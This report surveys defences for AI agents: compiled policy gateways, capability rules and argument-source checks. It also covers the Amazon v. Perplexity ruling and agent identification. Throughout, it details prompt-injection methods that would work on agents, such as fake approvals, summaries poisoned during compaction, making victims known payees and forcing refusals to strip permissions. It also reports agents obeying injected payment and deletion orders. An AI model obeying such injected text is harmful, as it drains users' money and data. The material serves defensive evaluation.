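Many companies have written rules for their staff, such as an airline's conditions for changing a ticket. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues built at the company Corners, turns such a document into rules for a gateway. Software splits the document into clauses. A language model reads them five times and proposes rules, each of which attaches a condition from a fixed list to particular tools. A compiler checks the proposed rules and keeps those that appear in most of the five readings. The gateway then makes each decision in a few microseconds,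 without using a model.

The gateway relies only on tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's claims. If an injected email leads the agent to treat a transfer as approved by the user, the gateway still has no record of an approval.

Many of the model's proposals could not have worked as written. A retailer's policy required staff to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model proposed blocking every tool until then, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so nobody could have got past this step. The airline's policy required the customer's confirmation before any change, and the model applied this to eight tools that only look things up or calculate. The compiler found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposals for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals,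 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time staff should make them. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests during successful tasks. They missed a smaller error in the airline's rules, where a ban on modifying basic economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed.

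The compiled rules worked well on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that comes with its own written policies. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the retail agent's share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure becomes 36.8% if the confirmation clause is read to let a single "yes" cover several changes announced together. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gateway as without it but completed slightly more tasks.

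The same test is one of the few to compare hand-written rules with compiled ones. The airline agent completed 42.8% of its tasks under 16 rules that the researchers wrote by hand, 47.6% under 10 rules compiled with a small model on the company's own computers, and 46.4% under rules compiled with a larger commercial model. With only 50 tasks, this is weak evidence that compiled rules are better, but it suggests that an agent using them would not complete many fewer tasks.

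### Harms that the policy never forbade

AgentDojo has no written policy to compile, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each of its four settings. The banking page became three rules:

- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has identified or who are already in the account's history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may not make a change that nothing in the user's own messages asks for.

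These rules reduced the number of successful attacks on an agent running the model Gemma 4 from 134 of 288 to zero. The agent still tried to send money to the attacker's account or set the attacker's password in 122 cases, but the gateway refused every time, so this result does not depend on the model's caution. Attacks that falsely claimed the user's approval also failed.

Even so, in 8 of the 288 cases, the agent obeyed an injected instruction to make a payment but sent the money to somebody in the account's history instead of the attacker. With Llama 3.3 as its model, the agent did this in 11 of 140 cases and sent $41,250. It sent $40,000 of that in four payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo did not count these cases as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

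The policy permitted the payments because it allowed any payment to a known payee, and the software that checked the third rule treated every such payment as one the user had requested. Someone who wanted to hurt Nora without robbing her could make her agent send all her savings to her landlord. A thief might also become a known payee by first sending her a small sum, if the bank's history includes people who have paid her. AgentDojo's attackers cannot create transactions, so the test did not cover this method.

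The benchmark can also overstate the number of attacks that cause harm. For one goal in the Slack setting, AgentDojo checks the calls the agent attempted, whether or not they took effect. Llama kept trying to invite an attacker to the workspace after each refusal, so the benchmark recorded 11 successes in 105 cases, or 10.5%, although the attacker never got in. Across the Slack, travel and office settings, it recorded 21 successes against Llama, but a harmful call took effect in only two. In one of these, the policy allowed the agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named.

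Neither count includes the harm in nine office cases where the agent deleted the user's emails or files as the attacker instructed. AgentDojo recorded these attacks as failures because the attacker's goal also included stealing data. A low attack success rate is therefore better evidence that attackers fell short of their full goal than that users lost nothing.

### Hand-written rules against generated ones

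In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) compared hand-written policies with Progent on the same 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. They wrote one policy for each setting and did not change it once testing began. Under the banking policy, the agent may make a payment only for a listed purpose, such as paying a bill, and only after obtaining permission to check the balance. The permission to pay lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must also appear in a source that the policy marks as trusted, such as the user's request.

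AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1%, and Progent cut it to about the same level. Under attack, the agent completed 74.9% of its legitimate tasks with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. Progent's model often limited an argument to the values it predicted from the request, so the agent could not use a legitimate value that it discovered later.

The comparison gives the hand-written rules an advantage, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had read the descriptions of all the benchmark's tasks before they wrote their policies, whereas Progent's model had only one request at a time. A company whose agents do the same few jobs every day can prepare in the same way, but Nora can't, because she doesn't know what she will ask for next month. Each system also ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

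Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap only made the agent say something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy did not restrict or a field that the policy's writers had forgotten to mark as untrusted.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which creates a different risk. The score starts at 0.8, and every refused call lowers it by 30%. After three refusals in a row it is

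0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27

Below 0.3, the agent loses all its permissions. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker who cannot steal anything could still provoke three refusals so that Nora's bills go unpaid.

### Attacks that need no new tool

Choosing which tools an agent may use is the easier part of writing a policy. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compares the tools that each AgentDojo attack needs with those that the user's task needs. In 524 of 629 cases, the attack needs at least one tool that the task does not. In 85, the attacker can use the task's own tools with a different argument, such as another account number. The remaining 20 are mostly travel attacks without a harmful tool call to compare.

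Misuse of a permitted tool is most common in banking, where it accounts for 42 of the 144 cases, or 29%. In tests on four models, a filter that removed unneeded tools stopped many attacks that required a new tool but was noticeably less effective against those that did not.

Li and colleagues' ToolFence has a model write rules for each request, as Progent does, but its rules can also specify where an argument must come from. For example, a rule might require an account number to appear in the user's request or in the output of a particular tool. If the agent later needs a permission that the rules omit, a separate model decides whether to add it.

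Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it, using Llama 3.3 on another set of attacks, Agent Security Bench. Without the argument checks, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while utility hardly changed. Without the option to add permissions, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. Attacks spread over many emails, files and calendar entries were harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-Max, down from 76.3% without a defence.

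Checking where an account number came from does not help if the source itself is false. If Nora asks her agent to pay the bill in today's email, ToolFence can accept a thief's account number from that email because she chose it as the source. NOMOS would refuse the number because it is not in her payment history, but it would also refuse the first genuine bill from a new electricity company. In AgentDojo's version of this task, NOMOS blocked both the attack and the legitimate payment.

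Fei and colleagues prove that no system can avoid this choice by reading the text more carefully. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system accepts an account number when a legitimate company wrote the document, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. For any system with no information about authorship beyond the text,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the thief's bill is indistinguishable from a genuine one, the distance is 0, so the system must accept both equally often. To do better, it needs evidence of who wrote the bill, such as the electricity company's digital signature.

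### Which results can be compared?

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and known attacks. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for situations in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. People then review the rules before the gateway uses them. The researchers used half of the attack cases to build the rules and the other half to test them.

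The table gives the main results. "Clean utility" is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Test and agent's model | Rules | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |
| AgentDojo, 949 cases, GPT-4o | None | 45.6% | 81.4% | 73.6% |
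| | Progent | Similar to AgentCap | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| | AgentCap | 5.1% | 78.4% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, six styles of attack, Qwen3-Max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 55.2% |
| | ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 62.1% |
| AgentDojo, half of the cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| | Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| | ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| AgentDyn, half of the cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 8.6% | 76.7% | 72.9% |
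| | Progent | 1.4% | 21.7% | 24.3% |
| | ActGov | 0.7% | 60.0% | 51.1% |

Only figures for the same test and model can be compared directly. The attack success rate without a defence ranges from 6.1% to 46.5%, so ActGov's drop to zero on AgentDojo was much smaller than NOMOS's. NOMOS's rate of zero doesn't show that it is safer than AgentCap, whose rate was 5.1%, because one figure covers only banking and the other covers all four settings.

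Four of the five tests include Progent, all run by developers of competing systems. Progent usually preserved less utility than the competitor, but with DeepSeek on AgentDojo it preserved more than ActGov and let through only slightly more attacks. Its collapse on AgentDyn is harder to dismiss because it occurred with all four models Zhang and colleagues tried. A policy written before the task begins can't anticipate the third-party instructions in AgentDyn's tasks.

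Two of the competitors may have been tested on tasks that helped shape their policies. Yu and colleagues revised NOMOS's banking policy after seeing it block legitimate tasks in trial runs, so its utility in banking may be overstated. ActGov's clean scores on AgentDyn are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that it was scored on all 60 of the benchmark's legitimate tasks, probably including some that GPT-5.5 had seen when drafting the rules.

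### Strict rules and unfinished tasks

How much a strict rule reduces utility depends on the task. Under NOMOS, clean utility fell by 5 percentage points in the travel setting, 8 in banking and 22.5 in the office setting. In Slack, it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Banking users usually name the payee or have paid them before. Slack users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link in a message. An attacker's link arrives the same way, so the rule blocks both.

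One repair to the Slack rules shows the trade-off between stopping attacks and completing legitimate tasks. One rule checked the "recipient" argument of a call, but the compiler had also attached it to tools with no argument of that name, so it never blocked calls to those tools. With this fault, 14.3% of attacks took effect and the agent completed 57.1% of its legitimate tasks. After the repair, no attacks took effect, but the agent completed only 14.3% of those tasks. Few people would keep using an assistant that failed at six of every seven tasks, so a company might do better to let such an agent read and draft messages freely and have a person approve what it sends.

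Rules written for one set of tasks also work poorly on another. When Zhang and colleagues used the rules built for AgentDojo on AgentDyn's tasks, no attack succeeded, but clean utility was only 10.0%, compared with 60.0% for rules built for AgentDyn. The quality of the model that drafted the rules mattered too. In a version without human review, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rules allowed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks, while two other models' rules allowed only about 30%. The attack success rate stayed below 1% in every case, so a company that looked only at attacks would not have noticed the difference.

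### When a summary replaces the request

Progent was designed to write one policy at the start of a session and keep it. This suits a single task, but people give an assistant one task after another. Fei and colleagues ran 60 sessions of two tasks each, with no attacks. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions under the policy from the first request, and in 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for the second request.

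Writing a new policy each time requires knowing what the user asked for, which becomes uncertain in long conversations. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session approaches the limit, the software around the agent has a model summarise the earlier messages. This is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Every time, the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. A system like Progent, which takes the latest user message as the request, would base its next policy on that summary.

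In one banking example, the user asked how much they had spent in March. The agent found a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocked the payment because answering the question did not require one. The summary then listed the blocked payment as unfinished work, so the next policy permitted only one transfer, to the attacker's account.

Fei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini writing the summaries and GPT-4o writing the policies. They compared each new policy with the one before it:

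| What Progent took as the request | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account | Policy allowed the attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message telling the agent to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's request, repeated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A summary of the session | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Leaving account numbers out of the summary does not always prevent payments to the attacker. Across the banking tests, 410 summaries omitted the attacker's account, but 78 of the resulting policies still allowed the payment, often because they did not restrict the recipient.

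Newer models write safer summaries, but they still miss some false information. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked the injected instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number. They rarely marked a false account number that came without an instruction. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and then asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote it from the summary, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. When either model wrote the policy from the user's own messages, it never allowed that payment.

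Fei and colleagues propose keeping the user's messages word for word. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives, much as aiAuthZ does, and gives the policy-writing model only messages whose codes are valid. The agent can still read the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026, so the model that reviews the agent's actions no longer treats a summary as the user's words. In Fei and colleagues' tests, an imitation of that approach worked as well as their own, except when an attacker could write to the files where the software stored the conversation.

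They then replayed 40 attacked sessions. With policies based on the summary, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine of the users' tasks. With policies based on the verified messages, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13. Five of those policies would still have let the agent pay the attacker, because the users had never said whom to pay.

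## Amazon v. Perplexity and the dispute over whose permission counts

The rules for Nora's agent have so far come from Nora, her bank or the companies whose software she uses. A website the agent visits may also have a rule banning agents. If a shop admits Nora but not her agent, somebody has to decide whether her permission or the shop's counts. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this question in November 2025. The case led to the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and American computer-crime law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

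### A shopping agent in the user's own browser

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the appeals court, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests the next page. If the user has logged in, the request reaches Amazon from her computer and under her account.

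Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not let the company's AI products access its store. It repeated the refusal after the Assistant began shopping there. The dispute centered on Perplexity's choice not to tell websites when a user had switched on the agent. Perplexity could have done so in the user-agent string, a short text that browsers send to websites to identify themselves, and Amazon could then have blocked the agent.

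Such a label does not authenticate an agent, because any program can send any text. A site can easily use the label to block agents that identify themselves accurately, but not those that copy the label of an ordinary browser.

For a while, Amazon found another way to recognise the Assistant. Amazon says in its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity within 24 hours released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the Assistant's user-agent string after the block.

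### An injunction that never took effect

On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba wrote to Perplexity demanding that it stop "covertly" entering the store (Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025)). Four days later, Amazon filed a complaint arguing that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and said the demand threatened users' freedom to choose their assistants (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)).

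On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. The order barred Perplexity from letting the Assistant into the Amazon store and, according to Search Engine Land, required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. Before the week ended, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

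The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. On 10 September, it rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new filing as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could also matter for the hacking claim, because the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the facts the two companies had presented.

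### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 to punish hacking, and under a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. The losses included the hours Amazon's staff spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

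The Ninth Circuit concluded that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user was the one who had accessed them. The court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization.

The judges started from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system. To establish which computers communicate with which, they relied on a submission from outside organisations, the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). It explains that only the browser contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer. The Assistant could not be the intruder because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the tool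 to get in, and held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the store by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Amazon's reply has some force, because a user who asks for a kettle doesn't choose the links the Assistant follows to find one. The court accepted that the Assistant seemed to do more than an earlier browser extension that passively recorded what its users saw on Facebook.

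But the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that if Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, a customer who asked the Assistant to shop for a kettle might be guilty of helping. They doubted that Congress had intended this.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which Smith considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. This judgement concerned only what Amazon had submitted, so it gives little reassurance about browser agents in general, which are exposed to prompt injection because they read web pages.

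### How the court got around Power Ventures

The same court had seemed to settle the matter in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends through Facebook. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA, ruling that it needed permission from both its users and Facebook.

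The rule that both the user and the site must give permission appears to fit Amazon's case, since the customers agreed and Amazon refused. Chesney relied on it, but the Ninth Circuit avoided it by pointing out that the judges in 2016 had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. The rule therefore survives, but a court applies it only after finding that the company behind the agent accessed the site.

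The result may now depend on where an agent runs. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary by Zefang Wu, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. A shop would receive that agent's requests from a data centre rather than from Nora's laptop. If Nora told two agents to buy the same kettle, only one of the companies behind them might be liable for computer fraud.

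Wu proposes a different test, under which a company whose agent does what the user asked should normally inherit the user's permission, wherever the agent runs. The company would lose that permission if it used the session for its own purposes, for example by collecting prices for a database while logged in as Nora. This is closer to how delegation works than a test based on the location of a server. Its weakness is that the shop does not know what Nora asked for. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests it receives and obtain the remaining information during a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is a slow way to decide whether to admit an agent.

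### Two authorities over one purchase

Under the intersection rule, an agent may do only what its principal may do and has granted. When the agent visits somebody else's site, the site's owner has a say too. If *S* is the set of actions that the site allows agents to perform, the agent's authority becomes

*E* = *P* ∩ *G* ∩ *S*

Suppose a shop lets agents compare products and cancel orders but wants a person to make every purchase. Nora has told her agent to find a kettle and buy it for up to 60 euros.

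| Request by the agent | Could Nora do it? | Has she granted it? | Does the shop allow agents to do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare kettles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Buy a kettle for 45 euros | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Cancel an earlier order | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

Authenticating Nora more strictly would not change any of these results, because the shop already knows that she may do all three things. In the second row, the shop also has to know that an agent is making the request. The Assistant's requests came from a real customer's browser, so checking the password again would not have revealed that an agent was making them.

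A shop might want to enforce the policy this formula describes, but American law doesn't necessarily support it. On the facts before the Ninth Circuit, an agent that ignored *S* probably did not commit computer fraud under the CFAA. But the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass, and whether closer control over the Assistant could count as entering Amazon's servers.

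Terms of service bind the customer, so this route shifts the risk from Perplexity to people like Nora. Amazon may close the account of a customer who sends in a forbidden agent, though Wu found no sign in the case that it had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could also sue such customers. He fears that people would have to check whether they are allowed to use each site before visiting it. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and he also sees a case for the law to respect them.

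Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Amazon might likewise succeed against Perplexity on other grounds.

Amazon can also refuse to serve an agent it recognises. On 20 September 2026, it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. It told customers that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" would break the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon said it was concerned about security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

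### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon wants agents to operate openly. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and scrapes data from their accounts. Meta had already said that Muse keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

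A site has good reasons to want to know what is visiting it. A burst of logins from one data centre could come from a popular shopping agent or from a thief trying out stolen passwords. The site may need to slow down the agent and block the thief. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, a digital identity specialist, adds that identification can help settle who is liable when an agent exceeds its budget or buys the wrong thing. It could also let a site serve agents more efficiently.

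Sites also have commercial reasons to restrict agents. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest kettle sees no advertising and ignores offers to upgrade. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys goods from other retailers' sites. A shop that can recognise agents can exclude its competitors' agents as well as dangerous ones.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of the law would let any platform make a tool illegal by sending its maker a letter (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Journalists and researchers use similar tools to investigate platforms. In one project, researchers wanted to use fictitious profiles to test housing and job sites for racial and gender discrimination. The brief also cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than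 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, delayed or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them.

The survey covers a single platform, and the brief addresses criminal and civil liability rather than labels. But a compulsory label would give platforms a similar veto without their having to sue. It would also undermine some investigations, because a housing site that recognised a researcher's software could behave well until the software left. A research exemption would help only if researchers could use it without telling the site.

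People with disabilities may also depend on agents. If a site excludes every agent, customers who cannot easily use its pages may be unable to shop there.

Flanagan is most concerned about privacy. Ordinary web tracking might reveal that somebody visited several airlines. An agent's instructions could reveal that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, under a certain price, in time for a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. None of the companies involved needs all of this, but they could piece it together if the agent used the same identifier with each of them. How much a site learns depends on what the agent has to identify:

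| What the site learns | What it can do with the information | Main risk to the user |
|---|---|---|
| That the visitor is an agent | Apply its rules for agents | The site excludes all agents |
| Which company runs the agent | Contact or block that company | The site excludes a competitor's agent |
| Which individual agent it is | Limit or block that agent | Several sites link its visits |
| Whom the agent acts for | Hold that person responsible | Several sites link her activities by name |

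Many purposes need only the first or second row. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it. A shop where Nora has an account already knows her name, so it learns little more about her if her agent is labelled as an agent. A news site that she reads without logging in doesn't need to know whose agent has opened an article. If a site does need to recognise a returning agent, the agent could use an identifier there that it uses nowhere else, but then a site that bans an abusive agent can't easily warn the others.

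An agent's provider can still observe the user when the agent is hidden from websites. The EFF's brief explains that the Assistant may send Perplexity's servers details of the page and any browsing history that seems relevant. On 30 November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that users were suing over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

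### Signed web requests

Agents can identify themselves more reliably with a cryptographic signature than with a text label. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a program sign parts of a web request with a private key. Under Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request, so another program can't forge its requests. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so the site can't reuse the request elsewhere.

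If the company uses one key for all its customers, the signature identifies the company but not Nora, as in the second row of the table. The signature also doesn't show what Nora has allowed, so a site that handles money would also need something like a delegation token.

Signing requests works well for agents that run on a company's own servers, where the key can stay secret. It is harder for a browser like Comet. If Perplexity put the same key in every copy, somebody would soon extract it. A separate key for each copy would be safer, but it would let websites track the user. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its own servers, but it would then learn about every page the agent requested.

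OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, checks such signatures for its customers. Amazon's cloud division added signing to its browser tool for agents that year, and the IETF formed a working group to standardise the method. These companies handle a great deal of web traffic, so sites can adopt the method without building it themselves. But signing is voluntary, and a site can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from an agent or a person, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. Companies will have a reason to sign their agents' requests only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. If shops use the signatures mainly to block agents, these companies will probably stop signing.

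### Mandates that a merchant can check

For purchases, a merchant also wants proof that the customer agreed to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, provides this proof through mandates, which are statements the user signs cryptographically. If Nora is present, the merchant signs an offer listing the kettle and its price, and she signs her acceptance on her phone. If she is away, she signs her conditions in advance.

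Suppose a shopper signs a mandate for her agent to buy a kettle for up to 60 euros by Friday. The agent finds one for 45 euros on Wednesday and presents the mandate. The merchant checks her signature, the product, the price and the date, then accepts the order. It would refuse to sell the agent a 75-euro kettle or a toaster.

The mandate resembles the delegation token that Nora signed for her bank, but it can describe a single purchase. It has the same weakness if she describes the purchase loosely. A dishonest seller could fool the agent into buying a bad kettle for 60 euros, and the signature would still be valid. Checking the mandate can also cost her money, because a merchant that sees she would pay up to 60 euros has little reason to offer her the kettle for 45. A payment company could hide her limit from the merchant by checking the mandate itself and answering only yes or no, but it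 would then learn what she was shopping for.

Google announced the protocol with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The partner list shows industry interest, but not how many people pay this way. Wu describes two other arrangements that merchants can join. Shopify's "Agentic Storefronts" let agents find products and check out through Shopify's systems. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a merchant sell through an agent while remaining the official seller.

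These schemes avoid a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity because the merchant agrees in advance to admit agents, but they depend on merchants wanting to take part. A large shop can accept agents from companies that pay it a commission and reject an agent that would send Nora to a cheaper competitor. A researcher looking for inflated prices is even less likely to be admitted.

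## How identity and policy compare with other controls

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whose rules bind an agent. The other seven cases differ in how they settle that question, whom they authenticate, and what researchers have measured.

| Case | Authenticated party | Who writes the rules | Where the rules take effect | Duties | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAoS | Programs, by certificate | Administrators | Guards and enforcers near the agents | Simple ones | Speed and scale |
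| Moltbook | Holders of API keys; owners through X accounts | The platform | Almost nowhere at first | None | Exposed records and the timing of posts |
| Delegation tokens | User and agent | The user, with a model's draft | The service that the agent contacts | None | Nothing for the three tokens; flaws in tool servers that use OAuth |
| Bounded Agents | Every agent in the chain | Administrators | A gateway in front of the tools | None | 18 of 609 inserted attacks got through |
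| AgenticRei | Issuers of credentials, in simulation only | Administrators | An interceptor in front of the tools | Yes, with deadlines | Speed |
| aiAuthZ | The user behind each message | The gateway's operator | A gateway on a separate machine | None | All 44 harmful calls blocked, with the caller's role fixed in advance |
| Progent and NOMOS | Nobody beyond the ordinary login | A model, from the request (Progent) or a company's document (NOMOS) | A check on each tool call | None | 16 and 0 of 288 banking attacks succeeded |
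| Amazon v. Perplexity | The customer but not the agent | Amazon and the customer | Amazon's blocks and the courts | Not at issue | Nothing |

Only KAoS and AgenticRei handle duties, and nobody has published a test of either one under attack. The systems that researchers have attacked had an easier task in one respect, because every action in those tests went through the gate.

A policy gate checks an action after the model has chosen it and before it takes effect. A local check takes a fraction of a millisecond, though Kodathala cites a typical 53 milliseconds for a system that consults a registry in the cloud. The larger drawbacks are the work of writing the rules and the legitimate tasks they block. Other controls act earlier or later, and most of them don't require Nora to write rules.

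### Training the model to refuse

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and decline harmful requests. This training affects the model's choice of action, so it covers every tool, including those nobody wrote a rule for. Nora gets this protection without any work, but she cannot read or change what the model has learned. The protection also varies a great deal between models, as the refusal rates did in Kodathala's test.

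Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents. When the model itself was the only safeguard, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The low figure is impressive but probably too favourable. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned to the newer models might succeed more often. The testers used their own browser connection, so the result doesn't reflect any protections that either company builds into its own.

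### Screening text and actions

Some defences, such as spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change the text that the model reads. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested both on AgentDojo. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences when a program searched for attacks that worked against each one. People searching by hand found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

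Other defences have done no better against attackers who adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises one study in which attacks got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and another in which they got past all eight defences tested. A good score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence for any defence that depends on recognising wording. A list of approved account numbers doesn't have this weakness, because rewording an attack doesn't add the thief's account to the list.

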